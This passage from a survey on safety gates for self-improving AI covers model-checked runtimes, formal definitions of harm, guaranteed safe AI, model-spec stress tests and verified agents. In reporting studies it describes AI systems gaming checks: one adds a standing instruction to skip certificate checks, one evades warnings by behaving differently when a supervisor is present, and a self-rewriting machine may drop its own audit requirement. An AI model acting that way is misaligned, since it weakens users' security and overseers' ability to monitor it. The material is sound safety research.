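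To use the supervisor as a gate, we would need to know how often it wrongly approves something. Shi and colleagues had a stronger model review samples of the comments, and it rated about 92% of them correct, which is a good result for advice but is not a false-approval rate. The supervisor also needs more hardware than the training times suggest. A training step on a 7-billion-parameter coding model took 15.5 minutes instead of 14.9, but for all except the largest models the supervisor occupied four of the server's eight GPUs.

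An executable test with no randomness gives the same verdict every time on the same input. *VReAct* (2026) points out that this does not make the test correct, because it passes any error its rule does not cover. Tests can also reject valid results. In *VerifierBench*, a checker written by GPT-5.6-sol expected a user ID as structured data, but all nine valid results contained it as plain text. The checker rejected all nine before reaching the check it was meant to perform.

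*FinVerify* combines deterministic checks with a learned model, but only the deterministic checks can establish a violation. When the learned model reports a problem, the gate abstains, so the model can still hold up an acceptance.

### Release gates written before the code

Unlike a test, a model checker examines every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) presents a development process built around a model checker. The process governs Antahkarana, an open runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions).

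Each new capability needs an acceptance suite, a set of automated tests that the developer writes before the capability itself. Every later change must pass all the earlier suites too. Writing the tests first sets the standard before the system could benefit from changing it. Six invariants also apply throughout. The most important are that actions have only one route to the outside world, that the system may make its own policy stricter but not looser, and that it records every decision.

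A learned component gives each proposed action a risk score, which a control layer uses to decide whether to allow the action. If it does, it issues a single-use token for that exact action. The components that act on the world execute only actions that have a valid token. In one test of the runtime, 432 attempts to trigger an action by planting instructions in the agent's input all failed.

Soni's checker starts from the initial state of a small model of this machinery and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. There are 291. In all of them, three properties hold:

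- No action happens without a matching, unexpired token from the same time step.
- An agent does nothing in any time step after a supervisor pauses or stops it.
- No token works twice.

A checker with a bug could report success on any model, so Soni also runs it on three deliberately broken ones. The checker finds a 4-step violation in which an action bypasses the control layer, an 8-step violation in which an agent acts after being stopped, and a 5-step violation in which a token is reused. These are the shortest possible violations because the checker explores states in order of distance from the start. The test suite fails unless the checker catches all three.

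### What the 291 states establish

No sequence of events in the model leads to an action without a token, which no number of trial runs could show. This rules out a kind of design error that people easily miss, such as a token that survives a stop command.

The check does not establish that the runtime behaves like the model. Soni replayed a million execution records through the model to look for differences, and none were rejected. But those records were synthetic and legal by design, so they show that the model permits proper behaviour but provide little evidence about faults in the real code. The check would also miss a fault that needs more agents or more time steps than the model includes. Soni acknowledges this and lists a proof without the size limit as future work.

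The largest gap is that the model leaves out the risk score. If the learned component gives a harmful action a low score, the control layer issues a token, the action goes ahead, and all three properties still hold. The check proves that no action bypasses the control layer, but not that the control layer makes good decisions.

Soni then released six more versions of the runtime, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and reports that the original invariants held in each version. This is useful evidence that the method can survive ongoing development, though it comes from one developer assessing his own system, as the paper acknowledges.

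### Policy that can only get stricter

The rule on policy changes can be put precisely. Rank the verdicts from allow, through notify and soft block, to hard block, and let $v_P(a)$ be the verdict of policy $P$ on action $a$. A new policy $P'$ is at least as strict if

$$v_{P'}(a)\ge v_P(a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

If every change the system makes by itself meets this condition, each action gets a verdict at least as strict as under the original policy after any number of changes. The runtime compares the policies itself and ignores what the proposer says about them. It automatically applies a stricter policy that passes the tests, and sends a looser one to a person. In the demonstration, the system lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59.

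This invariant doesn't stop the system from becoming too strict. A run of false alarms could tighten the policy until the agent can do almost nothing, and only a person could loosen it again. A stricter policy can also be less safe, for example if it blocks the action that raises an alarm.

### The run from 20% to 70%

Soni uses another gate for changes to the system's abilities. The gate's model has only 72 possible inputs, so all of them can be checked. The gate adopts only changes that strictly increase verified accuracy and survive an adversarial test. Passing old tests is not enough, and the system's confidence in its own answers does not count. The system cannot edit the gate's criteria, and the runtime must be able to undo any change in one step.

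Soni tried this gate on real hardware with a small language model. The model proposed a new strategy for itself, the gate adopted it, and accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a candidate that raised only the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. On tasks that a model could already do, the gate adopted no changes. The runtime's other safety checks added 0.021 milliseconds to requests that took about 270 milliseconds.

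This was a single run, so it shows that the gate can work but not how often it will. Both rejected candidates also failed on accuracy, so a well-chosen fitness measure would have rejected them without any safety constraint. Neither was like candidate A, which scores higher but must still be rejected. The gate's adversarial test covers that case, but Soni reports no such candidate in the run.

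## Which safety constraints can be stated formally, and which resist it?

The gates described so far check constraints that someone has already made precise. How hard a constraint is to make precise depends largely on whether a computer can record the relevant facts. A computer can record which files a program writes and how much money it spends, so a check only has to read the record. Constraints on whether a person is worse off, or whether a model believes what it says, are much harder to formalise because no log contains those facts.

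### From spending limits to harm

Limits on files, network access and spending are the easiest to state. The working-folder rule limits files, and a network rule has the same form and requires every connection to go to an address on an approved list. Spending takes more care because the limit applies to a total. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One can spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if the agents act at once without seeing each other's decision, they spend 105,000.

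In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single program with access to the whole state accepts a proposal only if every invariant would still hold. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, including proposals caused by hallucinations or an attacker's planted instructions. The proof does not help if an invariant is wrong, because the program would enforce a mistyped limit of a million dollars as reliably as the correct one.

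Rules on the order of actions also require a memory of what has happened. For example, the system may make payment $x$ only if someone approved it earlier:

$$\forall t\;\forall x:\quad \mathrm{pay}_t(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists s<t:\ \mathrm{approve}_s(x)$$

A monitor can enforce this by keeping a list of approvals and refusing any payment not on it. As written, the formula lets the system pay twice on one approval, which Soni's single-use tokens would prevent. The formula also cannot establish whether the approver read the request. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer is harder to check, because the answer may still come no matter how long the wait has been. Adding a deadline solves this, since missing it is a definite violation.

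The next group covers output properties that a trusted checker can decide. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system whose improvement procedure is itself editable. Some of its benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which normally cause a secure connection to fail. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

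A gate could run each candidate's code against a server with an invalid certificate and reject the candidate if the code connects. This test gives a definite answer for the code it runs. But no method can determine, for every program, whether some input would make it skip the certificate check, as a later section explains.

Conditions such as "causes no harm", "does not deceive" and "leaves people in control" are the hardest. To detect a lie, a checker has to know what the system believes, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that nobody can reliably extract beliefs from an opaque model. Even that would not be enough, because people can deceive with true statements. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context. Whether people remain in control depends on what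 they could do if they chose to intervene, which a record of what they actually did may not reveal. (A later section covers formal statements of shutdown and deference.)

### Trying to define harm

Suppose a designer wants to replace "causes no harm" with a formula. The simplest approach is to list the forbidden states. If $B$ is the set of forbidden states and $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, the constraint is

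$$\forall t:\quad s_t\notin B$$

A household robot whose list of bad states includes "a vase is broken" may still knock over a lamp. A longer list helps, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The formula also leaves out who caused the bad state. If the list includes "someone in the house is injured" and a resident trips on the stairs, the robot violates the constraint whatever it does.

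Another approach is to measure how much the system changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The designer must choose both the baseline and the measure, and the obvious choices cause problems.

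Using the starting state as the baseline penalises changes the agent did not cause. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would be irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to preserve the starting state.

The baseline could instead be the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. In another environment, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome.

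Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Comparing the actual state with this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that moment, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it. The method therefore also compares how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

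For the measure $d$, a designer might use the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But after one irreversible action the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

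$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, lower if $x$ takes longer to reach from $s$, and 0 if $x$ is unreachable. In a test where the agent has to move a box out of its way, pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so the agent takes a slightly longer route to push it aside. In the experiments, this measure avoided all the failures above when combined with the stepwise baseline.

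The penalty is still a poor measure of harm. Suppose a room has $n$ vases, nothing else in the room changes, and the time needed to reach a state does not matter. There are $2^n$ combinations of whole and broken vases. After the agent has broken $k$ of them, it can reach only $2^{n-k}$ combinations, so the total penalty is $1-2^{-k}$. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. If there are a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking all of them is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

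Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed as an alternative, uses a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions in place of individual states:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\bigl|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\bigr|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the most reward of type $r$ that the agent could still collect from state $s$. If an action changes two such values from 0.8 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.3, because gains count as well as losses. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it does not need for its task.

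Both measures can miss serious harm because they track what the agent can still bring about, rather than what happens to people in the meantime. If an agent locks a person in a room and keeps the key, it can still reach states in which the person is free, and it could still collect most of any reward for freeing them, so either penalty may be tiny.

These measures are also hard to use in a gate, which would have to set a fixed limit on $d$. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If breaking the eggs and breaking a vase add equally to $d$, any limit that permits the omelette also permits breaking the vase. A penalty can permit the omelette and still deter breaking the vase only because the omelette earns a large reward, but a safety constraint is supposed to hold regardless of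 the reward.

A counterfactual definition looks at the person directly. Let $w_i(a)$ be how well off person $i$ is if the system takes action $a$, and let $a_0$ be a default action:

$$\mathrm{harm}_i(a)=\max\bigl(0,\;w_i(a_0)-w_i(a)\bigr)$$

This definition counts the locked room as harm, but it fails when something else would have caused the same damage anyway. If an agent deletes someone's only copy of a file a minute before a faulty disk would have destroyed it, the owner is no worse off, and the formula gives zero harm.

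The measured harm also depends on the default used for comparison. Suppose a patient's well-being would be 0 without insulin, 50 with half the proper dose and 90 with the full dose. A system that delivers half the dose does no harm compared with doing nothing, but 40 points of harm compared with normal care.

Designers can instead limit the added risk across a population. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is

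$$P(H\mid do(a))-P(H\mid do(a_0))\le\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the harmful outcome and $do(a)$ means that the system carries out action $a$. Suppose that ten out of a hundred patients would die without treatment, and that a drug saves those ten but kills ten others. The risk of death is 10% either way, so the drug passes even with $\varepsilon=0$. The individual formula would count ten harms, but applying it requires knowing what would have happened to each patient without the drug. No trial can observe that, because each patient either takes the drug or does not.

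Beckers and colleagues have defined harm using a formal theory of causation, and their definitions can handle cases such as the faulty disk. Someone still has to supply the default, a measure of well-being and a causal model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an architecture, which they call guaranteed safe AI, that makes those ingredients explicit. A world model predicts the consequences of each output the AI might produce. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least establish a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model allows the specification to restrict the consequences of outputs, rather than only which outputs may follow which inputs.

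The verifier can check an AI's outputs even if nobody understands how the AI works. This would suit a self-improving system, because a gate would not have to interpret new weights as long as every later output had to pass the verifier.

The proposal ranks each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 2 is a document in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets, and level 3 is a hand-written formula for a limited property. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

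Any guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

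Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Harm to people is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, Dickson argues, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. They would also need detailed measurements of that body to start from, and mapping just a millionth or so of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

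Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model does not solve the original problem, because the developer must still show that the model matches reality.

Proponents reply that a world model does not have to be precise. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it can be deliberately vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for the specification. Similarly, a checker could test whether any protein encoded by a virus's genes could help the virus enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no protein could, the virus cannot infect people.

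Ammann accepts that such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the terms used earlier, the check would be sound for infection but not complete. It would not be sound for harm in general, because a DNA sequence can do harm without a virus, for example if someone inserts it directly into a cell.

Sometimes a simpler condition can replace the difficult one. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list. The machine would need no model of the human body, although the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

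Another option is to pair an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps, which is easier than proving that everything the advanced controller might do is safe.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to establish safety for all of them. But almost no message would pass verification if the set included everything someone might do after reading it, and a smaller set may leave out what the reader actually does. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

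Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. Even if this is true, people may not be able to inspect those models. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability.

Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate prediction does not establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse. It presents this as a vision, supported by early results in which researchers could measure the error of a learned model.

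The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and hoped that developers and governments would then agree to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees.

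ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. The May 2026 plan says that an early international agreement on such checks has become less likely.

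The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. As of June 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure to formalise harm. But the programme has moved towards constraints that are easier to state, since a firewall's job is mostly to control which data gets through.

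### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of chatbots and general assistants mostly rely on long documents in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both combine firm rules with guidance that the model must use judgement to apply. The Model Spec separates rules that no user or developer can override from defaults that they can change.

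Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on judgement rather than rules because, although rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to spot, they cannot anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. It therefore reserves absolute prohibitions for a few cases where the stakes are very high and good exceptions are rare, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties.

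Guidance of this kind can contain contradictions and gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for them by generating requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values, produced more than 410,000 scenarios and gave them to twelve models from four companies.

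Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on scenario $x$ among a set of models $M$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{STD}\bigl(\{r_i^v\}_{i\in M}\bigr)$$

In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

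Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. Three models judged each response, which failed if most of them considered it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly. When five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies with the specification.

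The researchers found such a contradiction in requests for information that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Answering conflicted with the safety rules, while refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions. They also found gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges found all the responses equally compliant.

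The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three judges was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One response outlined a home-school science curriculum that omitted evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission.

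The study used scenarios designed to create conflict, so these percentages do not show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. Some failures may reflect poor training or a judge's mistake rather than a flaw in the document. OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, and newer models have replaced those in the study.

Disagreement of this kind matters more if a gate uses the document to accept or reject a model than if a developer trains a model on it. Training changes how likely different responses are, so the model learns some way of responding even where the document is unclear, and training doesn't require a decision about whether the finished model is acceptable. Training also doesn't guarantee that later versions will behave the same way, as the gradual loss of safety in the Absolute Zero models showed.

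A gate has to decide on every candidate, so the developer must choose the test scenarios, the judges and the number of failures to allow. These choices can matter as much as the document. In the scenarios with the strongest disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% if one objection was enough. A contradiction is also worse for a gate, because if two clauses conflict in a test scenario and the gate enforces both strictly, it rejects every candidate. A more practical gate would strictly enforce only the few absolute prohibitions and use the rest of the document to flag candidates for human review.

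### Learning the rules from warnings

A system might also discover its own rules from experience. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) presents EPO-Safe, a method in which a language model plans a series of moves in a small grid world. After each move, the model receives a single bit that indicates whether the move was dangerous but not why. After three attempts, it reviews what happened and writes up to ten rules for itself. It then tries again with the new rules, while its weights stay the same.

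In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box straight down earns 45 points but traps it in a corner, which reduces a hidden safety score to 35. Going around and pushing it sideways earns 43 on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred from the warnings alone that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and approaching from the west was safe, and it took the longer route. Without the warnings, it kept choosing the unsafe push.

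In a simulated boat race, the model got worse when it reviewed its attempts without warnings to learn from. It switched from a safe strategy with a hidden score of 20 to one that scored −10. With warnings, the median run on Claude triggered none in the final round in any of the five grid worlds. The method also worked in five text scenarios, on tasks such as migrating a database.

The learned rules are short enough for a person to review, and some would be easy to turn into formal constraints. One rule prohibits entering any cell marked W, and a program can check each move against it before the model acts. But the rules may leave out the underlying danger. In another grid world, the model learned to avoid a button that disables an off switch. Its rule describes the button as a hazard but does not mention the off switch, so the rule would not prevent the model from disabling the switch another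 way.

When half of all safe moves triggered a false alarm, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, though it fell by 59% in the worst environment. Gallego did not test missed warnings but suspects they are more harmful, because the model can filter out false alarms by comparing attempts but cannot learn from a warning it never receives.

One of Gallego's results suggests how this can happen. In an environment where a supervisor is present half the time, the median run on Claude ended with no warnings, but the median hidden score was 25, compared with 41 for the safe route. The warning goes off when the hidden score for a move is lower than the visible one. When the supervisor is present, both scores include the penalty for crossing a forbidden cell, so the model can cross it without triggering a warning.

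Gallego acknowledges that the rules cover only dangers the model has already encountered. This is acceptable in a grid world because every attempt starts afresh. Outside a simulation, the first warning about an irreversible action may come after the damage is done.

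## Which modifications can be proved safe before they are installed?

A proof can rule out a mistake before the system makes it, which matters most for mistakes that nobody can undo. Proof also holds up better than testing over a long series of changes, because small risks add up. If each change has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 37% after 1,000 changes and below 1% after 5,000. To keep the total risk to 1% over a million changes, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million. Confirming a risk that low by testing would take too many trial runs to be practical for every proposed change.

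Valid proofs from the same premises do not accumulate error in this way. If the premises are true, the thousandth conclusion is as certain as the first. The premises may still be wrong, but a 1% chance of an error in the hardware description, for example, applies once to the whole series.

The arithmetic assumes that the risk per change stays constant. If the first change carried a risk of 1% and each later one a tenth of the risk before it, the total would stay below 1.2% however many changes followed. A system that kept getting better at checking its own changes might achieve this, although more capable candidates may also be harder to check. The argument is weaker when people can notice and reverse a bad change. It is strongest for changes to the system's goals, its gate or its improvement procedure, because a mistake there can affect how the system judges every later change.

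### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of its program interacts with the environment while another, the proof searcher, looks for better versions of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

The searcher starts from a set of axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the initial program is, what the designer knows about the environment, and how much reward or cost each event brings. For example, one axiom states that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. Another axiom defines the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

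$$u(s,\mathrm{Env})=E_\mu\Bigl[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,\mathrm{Env}\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $\mathrm{Env}$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the average over what the environment might do.

The searcher then runs many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. Each program $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, and in round $i$ the searcher runs it for at most $2^iP(w)$ steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 in round 10. More probable programs get time sooner, but every program that can finish eventually gets enough steps to do so.

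Along with the proof, the program writes a proposed rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof states that

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{keep the current program at } t_1)$$

for some time $t_1$ that has not yet passed. The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software.

Keeping the current program means continuing to search for rewrites, so its value includes the value of whatever the search might find later. A rewrite that brings a small gain now but prevents a larger one later is therefore worse than keeping the current program. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, making a switch proved to pass this comparison has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the machine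 started with, so it may not be the best possible program. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, in which case a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

### Why higher utility does not mean safety

Even with true axioms, a Gödel machine's proof concerns expected utility. Suppose the machine has an expected reward of 100 and always keeps its audit log. A rewrite would raise the expected reward to 110 but has a 1% chance of disabling the log. If the utility function counts only the reward, the machine can prove that it should install the rewrite.

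The designer might subtract a penalty $M$ whenever the log is off. The rewrite is then worth $110-0.01M$, which still exceeds 100 if $M$ is below 1,000. If the chance of losing the log were 0.01%, the penalty would have to reach 100,000. Candidate A, in the earlier example, was certain to disable the log, so a penalty larger than any possible gain was enough. When a violation is only possible, any finite penalty leaves some level of risk that the machine will accept for the same gain.

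The alternative is to require a second proof, that the log stays on. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its own utility function and its condition for rewriting if the change is better by the old standard. Dropping the requirement for a second proof would let the machine accept more profitable rewrites, so the machine would have a reason to drop it. A proof that covers only the period until the next rewrite doesn't prevent this. To cover its whole future, the machine must prove that the new version will keep the log on through all of its own later rewrites. This requires reasoning about proofs that a successor will accept, which Löb's theorem makes difficult, as a later section explains.

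Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms within its limits of time and memory. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to imply how much reward each version of its code would earn on software it has never seen. The DGM avoids this problem by measuring performance on a benchmark.

### A proof that holds for any weights

A compromise is to test whether a change is useful and prove only that it is permitted. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, do this for agents that a language model designs. The model, called the planner, writes each agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent in turn calls other models to do parts of its work. The user supplies a precondition $\Phi$ and a postcondition $\Psi$, and the system looks for the agent $f$ with the highest average reward on a set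 of examples, subject to

$$\forall x:\quad \Phi(x)\Rightarrow\Psi(x,f(x))$$

So the reward comes from a sample, but the constraint has to hold for every valid input.

Nobody can prove what a language model will output, so the agents never use a model's output directly. Each call goes through a guard that enforces a contract made up of a precondition and a postcondition for that call alone.

In one task, for example, the agent receives a Dafny program with its specification and must add annotations that help the verifier to prove the program correct. A model can cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to prove. The contract therefore requires that the output is a readable Dafny program and matches the input in everything except annotations. The guard works as follows:

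1. It builds a prompt and calls the model.
2. It checks the output against the contract and returns it if it passes.
3. If the output fails, the guard adds the failed conditions to the next prompt and tries again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback, a short program that contains no model and that the verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

The first three steps are a form of rejection sampling, which draws samples until one meets a condition. The fallback in this task returns the original program unchanged. This may achieve nothing, but the returned program is readable and matches the original.

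The proof has two cases. Let $g_\theta$ be the guarded call to a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\Phi_l$ and $\Psi_l$ be its contract. An output either passed the check or came from the fallback. If it passed, it meets the contract because the check evaluates the contract itself. If it came from the fallback, it meets the contract because of the verifier's earlier proof. The weights play no part in either case, so

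$$\forall\theta\;\forall x:\quad \Phi_l(x)\Rightarrow\Psi_l\bigl(x,g_\theta(x)\bigr)$$

A developer can keep training the model without repeating the proof. If training makes the model worse, the fallback will run more often, but the contract will still hold. But a change to the agent's code requires a new proof.

The verifier uses these contracts to prove that the whole agent meets the specification. In another task, the agent must find a formula for noisy data when the user already knows that the true function is at least $x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. The verifier correctly rejected the candidate $y=ax+b$, in which small neural networks supplied $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, since the networks could set both to zero. It accepted $y=ax^d$ with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8, because every choice within those limits satisfies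 both bounds. Training then produced $a=1.11$ and $d=0.503$, close to the function used to generate the data, $\sqrt{1.23x}$, which is about $1.11x^{0.5}$.

### How well the agents performed

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task: annotating Dafny programs, serving customers with software tools, turning word problems into mathematical expressions, and fitting formulas. The table gives success rates for the first three, with violation rates in brackets. The baseline for program annotation is a hand-built agent. For customer service it is Agent-C, which enforces company policy, and for word problems it is CRANE, which restricts a model's output to a formal grammar.

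| Task | Best baseline | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Retail service | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| Airline service | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| Word problems | 44.7% (2.1%) | not reported | 66.0% (0%) |

On 35 formula-fitting problems, SEVerA found a verified answer to 33 and returned nothing for the other two. Formulas from PySR, a standard tool, broke the constraints on test data in 63% of problems, and those from LLM-SR, which uses a language model, did so in about a third.

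The constrained agents were also better at the tasks, which is surprising because a constraint can only remove options. Banerjee and colleagues explain that ruling out shortcuts directs the search towards better strategies. The guard's feedback also seems to matter. On HumanEvalDafny, a guard that retried without giving feedback on the failed conditions reached 88.8%, not far above the baseline's 86.9%. In the customer-service tasks, the unconstrained version of SEVerA had no information about the rules during its search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcing them.

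Some of the differences amount to only a few tasks. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks, but ten were used for training and two as examples for the planner, which leaves 38. A score of 52.6% is therefore 20 tasks, compared with 17 for the unconstrained version. Both used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Agent-C scored 47.3% with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be 18 tasks out of 38.

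The developers changed the model's weights in the word-problem task, where training with the guard in place raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. They could not train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used for the Dafny tasks, and training on the long customer-service conversations would have cost too much.

### What the contract leaves out

The same checks that enforce the contract also count the violations, so the violation rate of zero shows that the software works as designed, but not that the checks are correct. The proof assumes that the checks, the axioms the user supplies, and the tool that translates verified Dafny code into Python are all correct.

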